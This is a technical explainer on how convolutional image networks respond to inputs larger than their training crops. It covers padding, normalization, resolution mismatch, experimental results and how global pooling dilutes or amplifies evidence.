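# Convolutional networks run on larger images than they were trained on, and what this does to reliable perception

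## What a larger input changes in a convolutional network

A convolutional network is an image-processing program whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights, which are numbers that an optimisation procedure has fitted to example images. Such networks sort photographs into categories, label the pixels that belong to a road, sharpen blurred pictures and find traffic lights for vehicles. Developers usually fit the weights on small pieces of images, all of one size, and then run the network on much larger images. Most architectures allow this without an error message, but the network may work less well on the larger images, depending on the kinds of layers it contains.

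MPRNet, a network that removes motion blur from camera frames, was trained on squares of 256 × 256 pixels cut from frames of 720 × 1280, but in use it takes the whole frame at once. The squares are *training crops*. The height and width, in pixels, of the array that goes into the network are the *input size*, and a difference between the input size in training and the input size in use is an *input size shift*. Here, the whole frame has about fourteen times as many pixels as a training crop. The network still runs without error, but *Improving Image Restoration by Revisiting Global Information Aggregation* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows an example in which it left blur in the whole frame that it removed when the frame was first cut into pieces.

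### How each layer responds to size

Most layers in such a network are convolutions. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across its input. At each position, it multiplies each weight by the input value beneath it and adds the products to get one output value. The grid of output values is a *feature map*. A layer normally has many kernels, each producing its own feature map, or channel. Each kernel uses the same weights at every position. Hadji and Wildes (2018), in *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, attribute the small number of weights that these networks need to this sharing. Sharing also lets a convolution run on an image of any size, because a larger image only adds positions.

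Two settings determine how many stops there are. The stride is the distance from one stop to the next, so a stride of 2 roughly halves the height and width of the output. Zero padding surrounds a feature map with zeros, "extra pixels of filler" in the words of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), so that a convolution does not shrink it. For an input $i$ pixels wide, a kernel of width $k$, a stride $s$ and $p$ zeros on each side, Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, give the output width as

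$$o = \left\lfloor \frac{i + 2p - k}{s} \right\rfloor + 1.$$

A 3 × 3 kernel with a stride of 2 and one zero of padding on each side turns 224 pixels into 112, and 720 into 360. The input size $i$ can be any value, provided the kernel fits. Pooling layers follow the same arithmetic because they also slide a window over the input, and they output the largest value or the mean in each window.

The *receptive field* of an output value is the set of input pixels that can influence it, and stacking layers widens it. In their VGG paper, *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) point out that two 3 × 3 convolutions in a row draw on 5 × 5 pixels and three draw on 7 × 7. Long, Shelhamer and Darrell (2014) give the general rule in *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*. If the layers so far have a receptive field of width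 $k'$ and a total stride of $s'$, a further layer with kernel width $k$ extends the receptive field to $k' + (k-1)s'$. This expression does not include the input size, so a network's receptive field covers the same number of pixels on a large image as on a small one.

Between the convolutions there are usually normalization layers, which shift and rescale the values in each channel. The two common kinds have nearly the same formula and respond to input size in opposite ways. Batch normalization subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation. During training it computes both from the current batch of images. After training, as Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, specify, it uses fixed values gathered over the training data, and the layer becomes one unchanging linear formula for each channel. An image of 720 × 1280 pixels passes through the same formula as a crop. (The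 constants themselves still come from crops.)

Instance normalization computes its statistics afresh for every image, over the full height $H$ and width $W$ of the feature map. In the definition by Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2016), in *Instance Normalization*, the mean of one channel is

$$\mu = \frac{1}{HW} \sum_{l=1}^{W} \sum_{m=1}^{H} x_{lm},$$

and the layer goes on computing it after training. *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization* (2017) draws exactly this contrast with batch normalization. A bright patch in the bottom right corner of the image can therefore change the output in the top left. A layer that computes one statistic over the whole feature map in this way is a *global operation*.

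### Where the fixed input size came from

Older image classifiers had a fixed input size. He, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Spatial Pyramid Pooling in Deep Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition*, traced the restriction to the fully connected layers at the end of the network. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for each pair of input and output values. In VGG, for example, the convolutional part turns a 224-pixel image into 512 channels of 7 × 7 values, or 25,088 values, and the first fully connected layer has a weight connecting each of these to each of its 4,096 outputs. A 448-pixel image produces 14 × 14 values per channel, or 100,352 in total. The layer has no weights for three quarters of them, so the program stops.

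One way around this is to treat the fully connected layer as a convolution whose kernel covers the whole map it was trained on. At test time, Simonyan and Zisserman converted their first fully connected layer to a 7 × 7 convolution. This kernel fits in 8 × 8 positions on a 14 × 14 map, so the network outputs a grid of 64 sets of class scores instead of one set, and they averaged the grid. *OverFeat* (Sermanet, Eigen and colleagues, 2013) had already described this growth in the output, with one output for each window of the larger image. Overlapping windows share computations, which saves time. Long and colleagues obtained a 10 × 10 grid from a 500 × 500 image in 22 milliseconds, more than five times faster than running the classifier on each window separately.

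Many later classifiers instead use *global average pooling*, which replaces each channel of the last feature map with its mean over all positions. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed it as a substitute for the fully connected layers. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced the widely used ResNet classifiers, keeps a single fully connected layer and puts the averaging before it. ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels at that point, so 2,048 numbers reach the last layer whether the map was 7 × 7 or 14 × 14. A larger image therefore causes no size mismatch, and the engineer sees no error message.

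### Why developers train on crops

Memory is the first obstacle to training a network on the whole frames it will later process. Training has to keep the feature maps of many layers in memory at once, and each map grows with the input. Chu and colleagues report that on a graphics processor with 32 gigabytes of memory, the training crops for Restormer, a large restoration network, could be at most 384 × 384 pixels. That is 16% of the area of a 720 × 1280 frame.

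Cropping also multiplies the training data, a form of data augmentation. A 256-pixel square fits into a 720 × 1280 frame at nearly half a million positions (465 × 1,025). Crops from neighbouring positions are almost duplicates, but each one gives the optimiser a slightly different picture. Sermanet and colleagues cut five random crops of 221 × 221 from every image and added their mirror images. Another reason to crop, mentioned by Kaiming He and colleagues, is that the software of the time ran best on inputs of one fixed size.

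Some guidance even recommends deliberately changing the input size between training and prediction. *High-Resolution Semantic Labeling with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), which covers labelling every pixel of an image, suggests training on small patches, to add variety to each batch, and then predicting on the largest patch that fits in the graphics processor's memory.

### Magnification and a wider view

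An input can grow in two different ways. *Magnification* enlarges the input by resizing it, so that each object covers more pixels. He and colleagues did the reverse for part of their training, shrinking regions of 224 × 224 pixels to 180 × 180, which lowered the resolution but kept the content the same. A *wider view* enlarges the input by including more of the scene, while each object covers the same number of pixels. The deblurring network's input grows only in this second way, because restoration work avoids resizing, which can lose detail. Other systems combine the two, for instance when a developer resizes an image and also takes a larger crop from it.

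ResNet and MobileNet classifiers, for example, have five layers with a stride of 2, so they downsample their input by a factor of $2^5 = 32$. A 224-pixel input shrinks to 112, 56, 28, 14 and finally 7, while a 448-pixel input ends at 14. *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues, 2019) reports the same two map sizes for ResNet-50. Suppose the 224-pixel image contains a square object 64 pixels wide. The table shows this object in three different 448-pixel inputs. In the last column, the view is 1.6 times as wide and the scene is magnified 1.25 times.

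| | 224 pixels | 448, magnification | 448, wider view | 448, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final feature map | 7 × 7 | 14 × 14 | 14 × 14 | 14 × 14 |
| Input pixels from one final position to the next | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Width of the object in pixels | 64 | 128 | 64 | 80 |
| Width of the object in final positions | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Object's share of the image area | 8.2% | 8.2% | 2.0% | 3.2% |

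The weights, the receptive field in pixels and the 32-pixel spacing are the same in every column. Under magnification, a receptive field of fixed width covers less of the scene, so one that used to take in the whole object may now take in half of it. Touvron and colleagues stress that convolutional networks have no predictable response to a change of scale and have to learn one from examples. Moderate magnification still raised accuracy in their tests, because of how the training crops are made. Under a wider view, the object's own pixels stay the same, but its weight in any average over the whole map falls to a quarter. "Doubling the resolution" can describe either change.

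For comparison, a network of this kind would turn the 256-pixel training crop into a map of 8 × 8 positions and the 720 × 1280 frame into one of 23 × 40. Its final average would cover 920 positions for the frame, instead of the 64 it covered in training.

### Changes of camera, blur and weather

Objects also change their size in pixels when the input size stays put. Touvron and colleagues model an object's apparent size as

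$$r = \frac{fR}{Z},$$

where $R$ is its real size, $Z$ its distance and $f$ the focal length of the camera expressed in pixels. For ordinary fields of view $f$ is close to $\sqrt{HW}$, which gives about 960 for a frame of 720 × 1280. A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall is then some 41 pixels tall at 40 metres and 82 at 20 metres. No input size shift has taken place; the car has driven closer.

A new camera does not always cause an input size shift. If it has twice as many pixels in each direction and a lens with the same angle of view, $f$ doubles. Feeding the whole frame into the network then makes the input larger and magnifies the scene. If the software first scales the frame back down to the old size, the input size stays the same, though the noise and sharpness of the picture may differ. Blur, rain and darkness change the values of the pixels but not their number, so a collection of foggy and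 blurred test images, all at the size of the training crops, contains no input size shift. Software alone can cause an input size shift by cropping or resizing the same recording differently. This makes the shift unusually easy to isolate, because an engineer can run one stored frame at two sizes and keep everything else constant.

### The locality rule

The behaviour of the convolutional part follows from its form. Long and colleagues cover convolution, pooling and the simple functions applied to single values with one formula. In slightly simplified notation, a layer with kernel width $k$ and stride $s$ computes

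$$y(i,j) = F\big(x(si+a,\; sj+b)\ \text{for}\ a, b = 0, \dots, k-1\big).$$

Here $y(i,j)$ is the output at position $(i,j)$, the $x$ values are the inputs in a small neighbourhood, and $F$ is the same function at every position. The position only determines which inputs $F$ receives, and the height and width of the image do not appear in the formula. A stack of such layers has the same form. A purely local operation therefore gives the same output whatever the input size, as long as its whole receptive field lies inside the image. Touvron and colleagues put this a little more loosely when they call a change of crop size "approximately transparent" to the convolutional layers.

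The classifier above produces outputs at fixed intervals of 32 pixels, so the same patch gives the same output only if it sits at the same place relative to that grid. In the network of Sermanet and colleagues the interval was 36 pixels, and they blamed poor alignment between objects and windows for lost accuracy. They repeated the last pooling step at every offset, which cut the interval to 12 pixels. With one network at a single scale, this reduced the share of images whose correct class was missing from the top five guesses only from 17.12% to 16.97%, so the grid had little effect in this case.

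Magnification, global operations and borders limit the rule that equal pixels produce equal outputs. The rule doesn't cover a magnified object, because enlarging an object changes its pixels. Global operations let every pixel of the image affect every output through a shared statistic. Borders matter because a network running on a crop has zeros just outside the crop's edge, while in the whole image the neighbouring part of the picture fills that place, as Simonyan and Zisserman observe. The same patch near the edge of a crop therefore produces different values when the network runs on the whole image.

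Border effects can reach far inward. In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) investigated a traffic light detector that found a light in one video frame and missed it in the next. They gave the detector an all-zero image, so any pattern in its feature maps had to come from the padding. The first map was uniform, the second differed along a one-pixel rim, and in later layers the rim thickened into lines that moved towards the interior. The detector gave a clearly visible traffic light in the affected area a score of 7%. Shifting the image up or down restored a high score, as did padding with mirrored pixels instead of zeros.

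The input size also determines on which sides the zero padding takes effect. Alsallakh and colleagues show that in ResNet and MobileNet classifiers, a layer with a stride of 2 uses the padding on opposite sides equally only if its input has an odd number of rows and columns. All five such layers meet this condition for image sizes of the form $32a + 1$, such as 225 or 257, but none do for a 256-pixel training crop. When a frame is 720 pixels high, the first four layers receive an even number of rows, but the fifth receives 45, so its kernel reaches the zeros at the bottom, which never happened in training.

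## Object size in pixels and classifier accuracy

The locality rule does not cover magnification. How a classifier responds to it depends heavily on how large objects were in the training crops. Standard preprocessing makes objects larger in training than in testing, even when the network receives 224 × 224 pixels both times, and Touvron and colleagues calculated the difference.

### How random crops enlarge objects

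In training, a routine called RandomResizedCrop picks a random rectangle in the photograph and resizes it to a training crop $K_{\text{train}}$ pixels wide. In testing, the program resizes the whole photograph so that its shorter side is $K_{\text{image}}$ pixels, then cuts a square from the centre. Usually $K_{\text{train}}$ is 224, $K_{\text{image}}$ is 256, and the central square is 224 pixels wide.

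Suppose for simplicity that the photograph and the random rectangle are both square. Let $L$ be the width of the photograph in pixels, and let $\sigma$ be the width of the rectangle as a fraction of $L$. The training routine stretches $\sigma L$ pixels to $K_{\text{train}}$, while the test routine turns $L$ pixels into $K_{\text{image}}$. An object $r$ pixels wide in the original photograph therefore has the widths

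$$r_{\text{train}} = \frac{K_{\text{train}}}{\sigma L}\, r, \qquad r_{\text{test}} = \frac{K_{\text{image}}}{L}\, r.$$

Dividing one by the other removes both $r$ and $L$:

$$\frac{r_{\text{test}}}{r_{\text{train}}} = \sigma \cdot \frac{K_{\text{image}}}{K_{\text{train}}}.$$

The routine chooses the rectangle's share of the area, $\sigma^2$, with equal probability anywhere between 0.08 and 1, so $\sigma$ runs from $\sigma_- = 0.28$ to $\sigma_+ = 1$. Its mean is

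$$\mathrm{E}[\sigma] = \frac{2}{3} \cdot \frac{\sigma_+^3 - \sigma_-^3}{\sigma_+^2 - \sigma_-^2} \approx \frac{2}{3} \cdot \frac{0.977}{0.92} \approx 0.708.$$

Multiplying by 256/224 gives an expected ratio of 0.81, which the paper reports as about 0.80, so on average an object in a test image is about four fifths as wide as in training.

A bird that spans a quarter of the photograph's width is always 64 pixels wide in testing. In training it is 56 pixels wide if the rectangle covers the whole photograph, 112 if the rectangle is half as wide, and about 200 for the smallest rectangle, which may well cut the bird in half or miss it. Roughly three quarters of the possible rectangles make the bird wider than 64 pixels.

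The correction is to magnify the test image by 1/0.80, or 1.25. Raising $K_{\text{image}}$ alone would push more of the scene outside the central square and could cut off part of the subject, since photographers tend to make it nearly fill the picture. Touvron and colleagues therefore enlarge the central square by the same factor, increasing the input from 224 to 280 pixels and keeping the framing the same.

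### Accuracy rises and then falls

They tested the prediction with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. The training crops were always 224 pixels wide. The table's third column gives the percentage of test photographs for which the network's top guess was correct. The last column comes from a control experiment in which the training routine resized each photograph by a fixed amount and then took a random crop of fixed size, so training no longer enlarged objects at random.

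| Test input size | Final feature map | Random resized crops | Fixed-size crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2 × 2 | 29.4 | 28.1 |
| 128 | 4 × 4 | 65.4 | 63.5 |
| 224 | 7 × 7 | 77.0 | 74.6 |
| 256 | 8 × 8 | 78.0 | 75.2 |
| 288 | 9 × 9 | 78.4 | – |
| 320 | 10 × 10 | 78.3 | – |
| 384 | 12 × 12 | 77.7 | 71.7 |
| 448 | 14 × 14 | 76.6 | 67.1 (at 440) |

With random resized crops, accuracy peaks at 288 pixels, the tested size nearest to the predicted 280. The prediction is approximate because it depends on which average is used. Dividing the bird's test width by its mean training width gives a ratio of 0.73 instead of 0.81, which raises the predicted size to 306 pixels. The accuracies measured at 288 and 320 pixels are too close to choose between the two predictions.

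The bird's width also accounts for the lopsided shape of the curve. At an input size of 288 pixels, the bird is 82 pixels wide, near the middle of its training range. At 448 it is 128 pixels wide, and about one training rectangle in eight makes it at least that wide. At 64 it is only 18 pixels wide, far below its training minimum of 56. The network has some practice at 18 pixels because other photographs contain smaller birds, but shrinking any given photograph takes its bird out of the training range much sooner than enlarging it does.

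The control experiment supports this account. When the network is trained without random enlargement, a larger test image raises accuracy by 0.6 points instead of 1.4, and accuracy is 7.5 points lower at 440 pixels than at 224. At 64 pixels the two networks do about equally badly, as expected if neither was trained on many tiny objects. The remaining 0.6 points must have another cause, plausibly the finer detail in the larger image, though the experiment doesn't isolate it.

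An engineer can also exploit this mismatch by shrinking the training crops. A ResNet-50 trained on 160-pixel crops reached 77.3% accuracy at a test size of 224 pixels, slightly more than the network trained at 224.

Accuracy also changes less smoothly with test size than it appears to in the table. When Touvron and colleagues increased the test size one pixel at a time, accuracy fluctuated and dropped at multiples of 32, where the final feature map gains a row and a column. The drop just after 256 was large. They therefore restricted their other tests to multiples of 32, so a result at 256 pixels is weak evidence about accuracy at 260.

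All these tests resize the photograph without widening the view. The 76.6% accuracy at 448 pixels is therefore weak evidence of how accurate a classifier would be on a camera frame that is larger because it shows more of the street.

### Retraining the last layers

Magnification also changes the numbers that reach the classification layer. In a ResNet-50, a function just before global average pooling replaces negative values with zero, so a channel's mean is zero only if every position is zero. At 224 pixels, each mean covers 49 positions, and 0.5% of the means are zero. At 64 pixels, each covers four positions, and 29.8% are zero. Large means also become more common, with the share above 2 rising from 1.2% to 11.9%. At 448 pixels, each mean covers 196 positions, and the means are less spread out than in training, with fewer at zero. The classification layer's weights were fitted to means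 over 49 positions, so it may do worse with means over more or fewer.

Changing the image size shifts the distribution of a network's pooled values, but this shift does not seem to be the main cause of the lost accuracy. Touvron and colleagues used a formula to map the pooled values at the new size back to their training distribution. The formula fitted the distributions closely, but accuracy at 448 pixels was 76.5% with it and 76.6% without it. A version that adjusted each channel before negative values were removed raised accuracy by 0.4 points at 64 pixels and lowered it by 0.9 points at 384.

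Fine-tuning, which means training an already trained network a little further, worked better. It used images at the new size, prepared as in testing, and changed only the classification layer and the last batch normalization layer. Accuracy rose from 77.7% to 79.0% at 384 pixels, from 76.6% to 78.4% at 448, and from 29.4% to 41.7% at 64. The best input size moved from 288 to 384 pixels, and the best accuracy rose by 0.6 points. Adjusting the classification layer alone gave 78.9% at 384 pixels, so adjusting the batch normalization layer as well added little at that size.

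On small inputs, fine-tuning the last layers recovered little more than a third of the gap to a ResNet-50 trained on 64-pixel crops from the start, which reached 63.2% at that size. Much of the remaining gap presumably comes from the earlier convolutions, whose weights suit larger objects. On large inputs, fine-tuning was as good as full training and took less than half the time. The network trained at 384 pixels throughout reached 78.2% at that size after 348.5 hours on one graphics processor, while training at 224 and fine-tuning at 384 took 151.5 hours.

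### Training at several sizes

Fine-tuning prepares a network for one new size, which the engineer has to know in advance. In *Mix & Match*, Hoffer, Weinstein and colleagues (2019) instead varied the size during training, choosing an input size at random at each step. In one mixture, they resized the images to 128 pixels in 60% of steps, to 96 in 20%, and to 224 and 256 in 10% each, for an average of 144. Because small images take less computation, they could also train on extra copies of each image, each altered differently.

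A ResNet-50 trained on this mixture scored 76.43% at 160 pixels, a size not in the mixture. The ordinary network needed 224 pixels and about twice the computation to reach 76.4%. A second mixture, with sizes from 96 to 320 pixels, beat the ordinary network at every size tested between 32 and 416, including several outside the mixture's range. The paper's highest accuracy, 79.27% at 288 pixels, came from a network trained at that size, so it isn't evidence about untrained sizes.

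All the networks were trained with the same amount of computation, but the mixed-size networks trained on more copies of each image per step, so these results can't be attributed to the variety of sizes alone. The mixed-size networks also needed new batch normalization constants for every test size, which Hoffer and colleagues computed from 200 batches of training images. This takes seconds, but their measurements don't cover a deployed system that keeps a single set of constants. The same recalibration made the ordinary fixed-size networks worse, which is consistent with the failure of distribution matching in the earlier experiments.

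### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The gap between the training size and the best test size persists under newer training methods. In *Input Resolution Downsizing as a Compression Technique for Vision Deep Learning Systems*, Morlier, Léonardon and Gripon (2025) trained ResNet-50s with the current recipe from torchvision, a widely used software library. The recipe trains on crops of 176 pixels and tests at 224, after resizing the photograph to 232. If the random rectangles have the same range of areas as before, the expected ratio of test to training object size is 0.708 × 232/176, or 0.93. The standard recipe now uses a larger input size for testing than for training, which brings object sizes in the two closer together. Morlier and colleagues also trained with smaller crops, down to 64 pixels, and again found the highest accuracy at test sizes above the training size.

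Larger shifts can reduce the accuracy of newer networks more than the ResNet-50 figures suggest. *DINOv3* (2025), a paper on a family of general-purpose image models, reports tests of ConvNeXt, a convolutional design from 2022. When the input grew from 256 to 512 pixels, the accuracy of the smallest conventionally trained ConvNeXt fell from 87.3% to 83.0% on ImageNet with corrected labels. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unfamiliar poses and settings, it fell from 44.5% to 27.1%. The largest version lost 1.5 points on ImageNet and 7.3 on ObjectNet. Both versions lost at least four times as many points on ObjectNet as on ImageNet, so a size test that uses only familiar photographs can understate how much accuracy a network loses on unfamiliar ones.

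ConvNeXts trained by distillation gained from the same change. In distillation, a small network learns to reproduce the outputs of a large one, here a transformer, which cuts the image into patches and lets every patch influence every other. The largest distilled ConvNeXt rose from 88.9% to 89.4% on ImageNet and from 59.3% to 65.2% on ObjectNet. The distillation recipe, which the paper describes for the transformers in the family, ends with a short phase of training on crops from 112 to 768 pixels wide, an extension of the fine-tuning idea of 2019. But the distilled and conventional networks also differ in their training data and objective, so comparing them can't show what the mixed sizes contributed. A cleaner test compares the large transformer before and after this phase. Its ObjectNet accuracy improved at large input sizes and dropped slightly at small ones.

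The rise and fall also appears outside classification. *ILIAS* (2025) is a benchmark for finding photographs of one particular object in a huge collection. On a scale where 100 is perfect, a large ConvNeXt trained at 320 pixels scored 10.3 at an input size of 224, 16.5 at 384, 12.7 at 512 and 7.6 at 724, which is a little over twice its training size.

More pixels don't always improve accuracy, even when training and test sizes match. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) compared X-ray classifiers, including ConvNeXts, that were trained and tested at the same size. Going from 512 to 1,024 pixels did not consistently help across three image datasets, although training the ConvNeXts took more than three times as long. If accuracy levels off or falls at large sizes, the reason may therefore be that the extra detail is not useful for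 the task. To distinguish this from a mismatch between training and test sizes, an engineer needs a network trained at the large size.

Wind farms need to identify birds perhaps a kilometre away, which may be only a few tens of pixels wide in an image. *What Input Resolution Is Required for Bird Species Identification* (Nishikawa, 2026) tested whether shrunken images still hold enough information for this. It shrank photographs of six species of birds of prey to 14 widths and compared two ways of classifying them. The first method enlarged each shrunken image back to 224 pixels and gave it to a network trained on sharp 224-pixel images. The second gave the image, usually at its reduced size, to a network trained at that size.

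For images 16 pixels wide, a ResNet-50 trained at that size scored 71.7%, while one that was not scored 23.9%, not far above the one in six expected from guessing. Both networks started from the same shrunken images, so missing information does not explain most of the second network's failure. At widths up to 48 pixels, training at the reduced size raised accuracy by between 15 and 48 points for all three convolutional networks. By 96 pixels, the gain was between 1.4 and 3.4 points. Training at the reduced size helped the convolutional networks in all 30 training runs at widths from 16 to 80 pixels. Large transformers with extensive earlier training, however, usually lost accuracy when retrained on small images.

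The experiment is only indirect evidence about input size shifts, because the network in the first arm always received 224 × 224 pixels and only the amount of detail in them changed. That arm's result is closer to what happens when a distant bird fills a few pixels of a sensor and software enlarges that region for the classifier. The nominal input size is still 224, even though the classifier is working far from its training conditions.

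It is less clear whether more accurate networks are also less sensitive to size. Kirupakaran (2026), in *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance*, reduced the input scale for 20 ImageNet classifiers, most of them convolutional, and recorded the smallest scale at which each kept a set fraction of its accuracy. The more accurate networks tolerated more reduction, with a correlation of −0.89, and the number of weights explained almost none of the remaining variation. The ConvNeXt results in *DINOv3* show a similar pattern for enlargement, with the smallest network losing the most accuracy. However, the methods section of Kirupakaran's paper doesn't give the fraction used, and the discussion misinterprets the residuals by describing networks that need a larger input than predicted as more tolerant. The correlation is plausible for shrunken images, but it can't be used to predict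 how networks handle enlarged ones.

### Encoders that do not depend on image size

Some researchers would rather remove the sensitivity to size than measure it. In *Vision encoders should be image size agnostic and task driven*, Prisadnikov, Paudel and colleagues (2025) argue that the task, not the image size, should determine how encoders work. Encoders are the parts of a vision system that turn an image into features for later processing. Part of their argument is about computation. If the upper half of a photograph is blue sky, it takes as much computation as the lower half, and a camera with more pixels increases the computation even if the task is no harder.

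A patch 16 pixels wide covers 8% of the width of a 200-pixel image but only 0.8% of a 2,000-pixel version of the same image, so it contains quite different shapes. Convolutional layers have the same problem. Training on random resized crops reduces this effect by exposing the network to many scales. The proposed remedy is to define each patch as a fraction of the image. The widest patch spans the shorter side, a patch at the next zoom level spans half of it, and so on. The program then resizes every patch to 16 × 16 pixels. With this method, enlarging the image leaves the content of each patch nearly unchanged.

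Their working example is a transformer that examines a few patches at a time, so it doesn't show that the remedy would work in a convolutional network. In a preliminary test with ordinary patches, processing the image in four portions gave 72% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 78% for a standard transformer that processed it all at once. That test measured how much accuracy is lost by working in portions and didn't vary the image size. *Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks* (2026) describes networks that are closer to standard convolutional ones and are designed to recognise objects at scales absent from training. It tests them on rescaled versions of small benchmark images, including traffic signs, with sizes varying by up to a factor of 4.

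Defining patches as fractions of the image helps only when the larger image shows the same scene magnified. If the camera instead takes in twice as much of the scene in each direction, a patch at a given zoom level also covers twice as much in each direction, and every object in it is half as wide. An object returns to its original size only at the next zoom level, where each patch covers a quarter of the area, and the encoder finds it only if it processes the right patch.

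## Averages taken over the whole input

By the locality rule, a wider view changes few of the convolutional features computed from an object's own pixels, but it changes any statistic the network computes over the whole feature map. Many classifiers compute such a statistic just before their last layer, and many restoration networks compute them at several points in the network. The same object can therefore produce a different output only because the image includes more of the scene around it.

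### How a wider view dilutes an object

With global average pooling, the score for a class is an average of local scores. Let $x_k(i)$ be the value of channel $k$ at position $i$ of the last feature map, which has $n$ positions. Let $w_k$ and $b$ be the weights and the constant that the classification layer uses for one class. The layer receives the mean of each channel, but it only multiplies and adds, so averaging last gives the same score:

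$$b + \sum_k w_k \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_k(i) \right) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( b + \sum_k w_k\, x_k(i) \right).$$

The bracket on the right is the evidence for the class at one position, or cell, of the map.

The following example uses invented numbers. A classifier reports a traffic light when its score is above zero. The traffic light fills 12 cells, each with evidence +10, and every other cell gives −2. On a 7 × 7 map, from a 224-pixel input, the score is

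$$\frac{12 \times 10 - 37 \times 2}{49} = +0.94.$$

A 448-pixel input with a wider view gives a 14 × 14 map. The traffic light still fills 12 cells, but there are now 184 others:

$$\frac{12 \times 10 - 184 \times 2}{196} = -1.27.$$

The classifier now misses the traffic light, although the light's pixels and local evidence are the same. For a map of $n$ cells, the score is $-2 + 144/n$, which is negative above 72 cells. An 8 × 8 map gives +0.25 and a 9 × 9 map gives −0.22, so widening the input from 256 to 288 pixels on each side changes the answer. Magnifying the picture to 448 pixels would spread the traffic light over about 48 cells. If the evidence in each cell stayed the same, the score would remain at +0.94.

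Whether the answer flips depends on what the surroundings contribute. If the other cells gave zero, the score would fall from 2.45 to 0.61 and the answer would still be yes. In a classifier with many categories, the answer depends on the difference between one category's score and that of its closest rival. Empty sky may favour neither, but parked cars and shop fronts, which are common in wide street views, can favour a rival.

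Objects that cover little of an image are hard to classify even when the training and test images are the same size. In *Needles in Haystacks*, Pawlowski, Bhooshan and colleagues (2019) trained networks to say whether a picture full of handwritten digits contained a 3. The digits were always 28 × 28 pixels, while the canvas grew from 64 to 1,024 pixels across. The 3 therefore covered 19.1% of the smallest canvas and 0.075% of the largest, where it appeared among 400 other digits. With about 11,000 training pictures, accuracy was reasonable when the 3 covered more than 0.3% of the canvas. Below that, it was poor or no better than guessing. For tumours in microscope images, the limit was about 1% of the image.

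Pawlowski and colleagues enlarged the canvases as a wider view would, but they trained a separate network for each canvas size, so their results measure how difficult the task is when training and test sizes match. A network trained only on 64-pixel canvases would presumably do worse on the large ones, because it would not have learned to ignore the added clutter.

### Taking the maximum instead

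Global max pooling keeps only the highest value on the map. In the traffic light example, the score is +10 on both maps, so the wider view does no harm. But in an image without a traffic light, a false response in a single cell is enough to cause a false alarm.

Suppose each cell has a 0.1% chance of a false response, independently of the others. The chance of at least one on a map of $n$ cells is

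$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^n,$$

which is 4.8% for 49 cells and 17.8% for 196. For the 920 cells of a 720 × 1280 frame it is 60%. Real cells are not independent, because neighbouring receptive fields overlap and one misleading reflection can trigger several cells at once. Clustering of this kind lowers all three figures, but the chance of a false alarm still grows with the area of the scene.

Pathology software has the same problem when it labels a whole tissue slide from thousands of small pieces. *Certainty Pooling for Multiple Instance Learning* (2020) explains that a few diseased pieces can be missed in a large healthy area when the software takes the mean, and that using the maximum instead can cause a healthy slide to be labeled diseased because of one wrongly scored piece.

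Which fault does more harm depends on the data. In the digit experiment, all the pooling methods did about equally well when the 3 was large, and the maximum did best when it was small. For the smallest tumours, the mean and a learned weighted average did best, though some of those training sets contained only about 20 different lesions. The comparison is also imperfect because Pawlowski and colleagues used instance normalization in the earlier layers, so even their networks with max pooling contained averages over the whole canvas.

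### Pooling between the mean and the maximum

Some pooling functions lie between these extremes. Lowe, Trappenberg and Oore (2021), in *LogAvgExp Provides a Principled and Performant Global Pooling Operator*, start from the idea that a picture contains a cat if there is a cat at the top left, or at the top right, or anywhere else. Classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Adding the probabilities for several places then corresponds to exponentiating the local scores, adding them up and taking the logarithm. This function, log-sum-exp, has the drawback that its output grows with the map: if all $n$ cells have the value $a$, the result is $a + \log n$. Dividing the sum by $n$ removes the growth and gives log-average-exp,

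$$\mathrm{LAE}(z; t) = t \log\left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{z_i / t} \right).$$

The temperature $t$ sets how strongly high values dominate. As $t$ approaches zero the result approaches the maximum, and for very large $t$ it approaches the mean.

The table applies these functions to the traffic light example. The last column is for an image with no traffic light, where one cell gives a false +10 and all the others give −2.

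| Pooling | Object, 7 × 7 | Object, 14 × 14, wider view | Object, 14 × 14, magnified | One false cell, 14 × 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.94 | −1.27 | 0.94 | −1.94 |
| Log-average-exp, $t = 4$ | 4.94 | 1.10 | 4.94 | −1.63 |
| Log-average-exp, $t = 1$ | 8.59 | 7.21 | 8.59 | 4.72 |
| Log-sum-exp | 12.48 | 12.48 | 13.87 | 10.00 |
| Maximum | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

With $t = 4$, log-average-exp detects the traffic light at both sizes and is not triggered by the false cell. But on the 920-cell map of a full frame, the score for the traffic light drops to −1.11. A moderate temperature raises the map size at which the flip occurs from 72 cells to about 350.

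The table also shows why dividing by $n$ is a choice with costs. Log-average-exp gives the same score under magnification and a lower one under a wider view, while log-sum-exp does nearly the opposite. The pooling layer receives only a list of values, so it cannot distinguish an input that has more cells because the object grew from one that has more cells because the scene did. (When the pooled scores go straight into a comparison between classes, the division makes no difference, because it subtracts the same $\log n$ from every class. It matters when a fixed threshold or further layers follow.)

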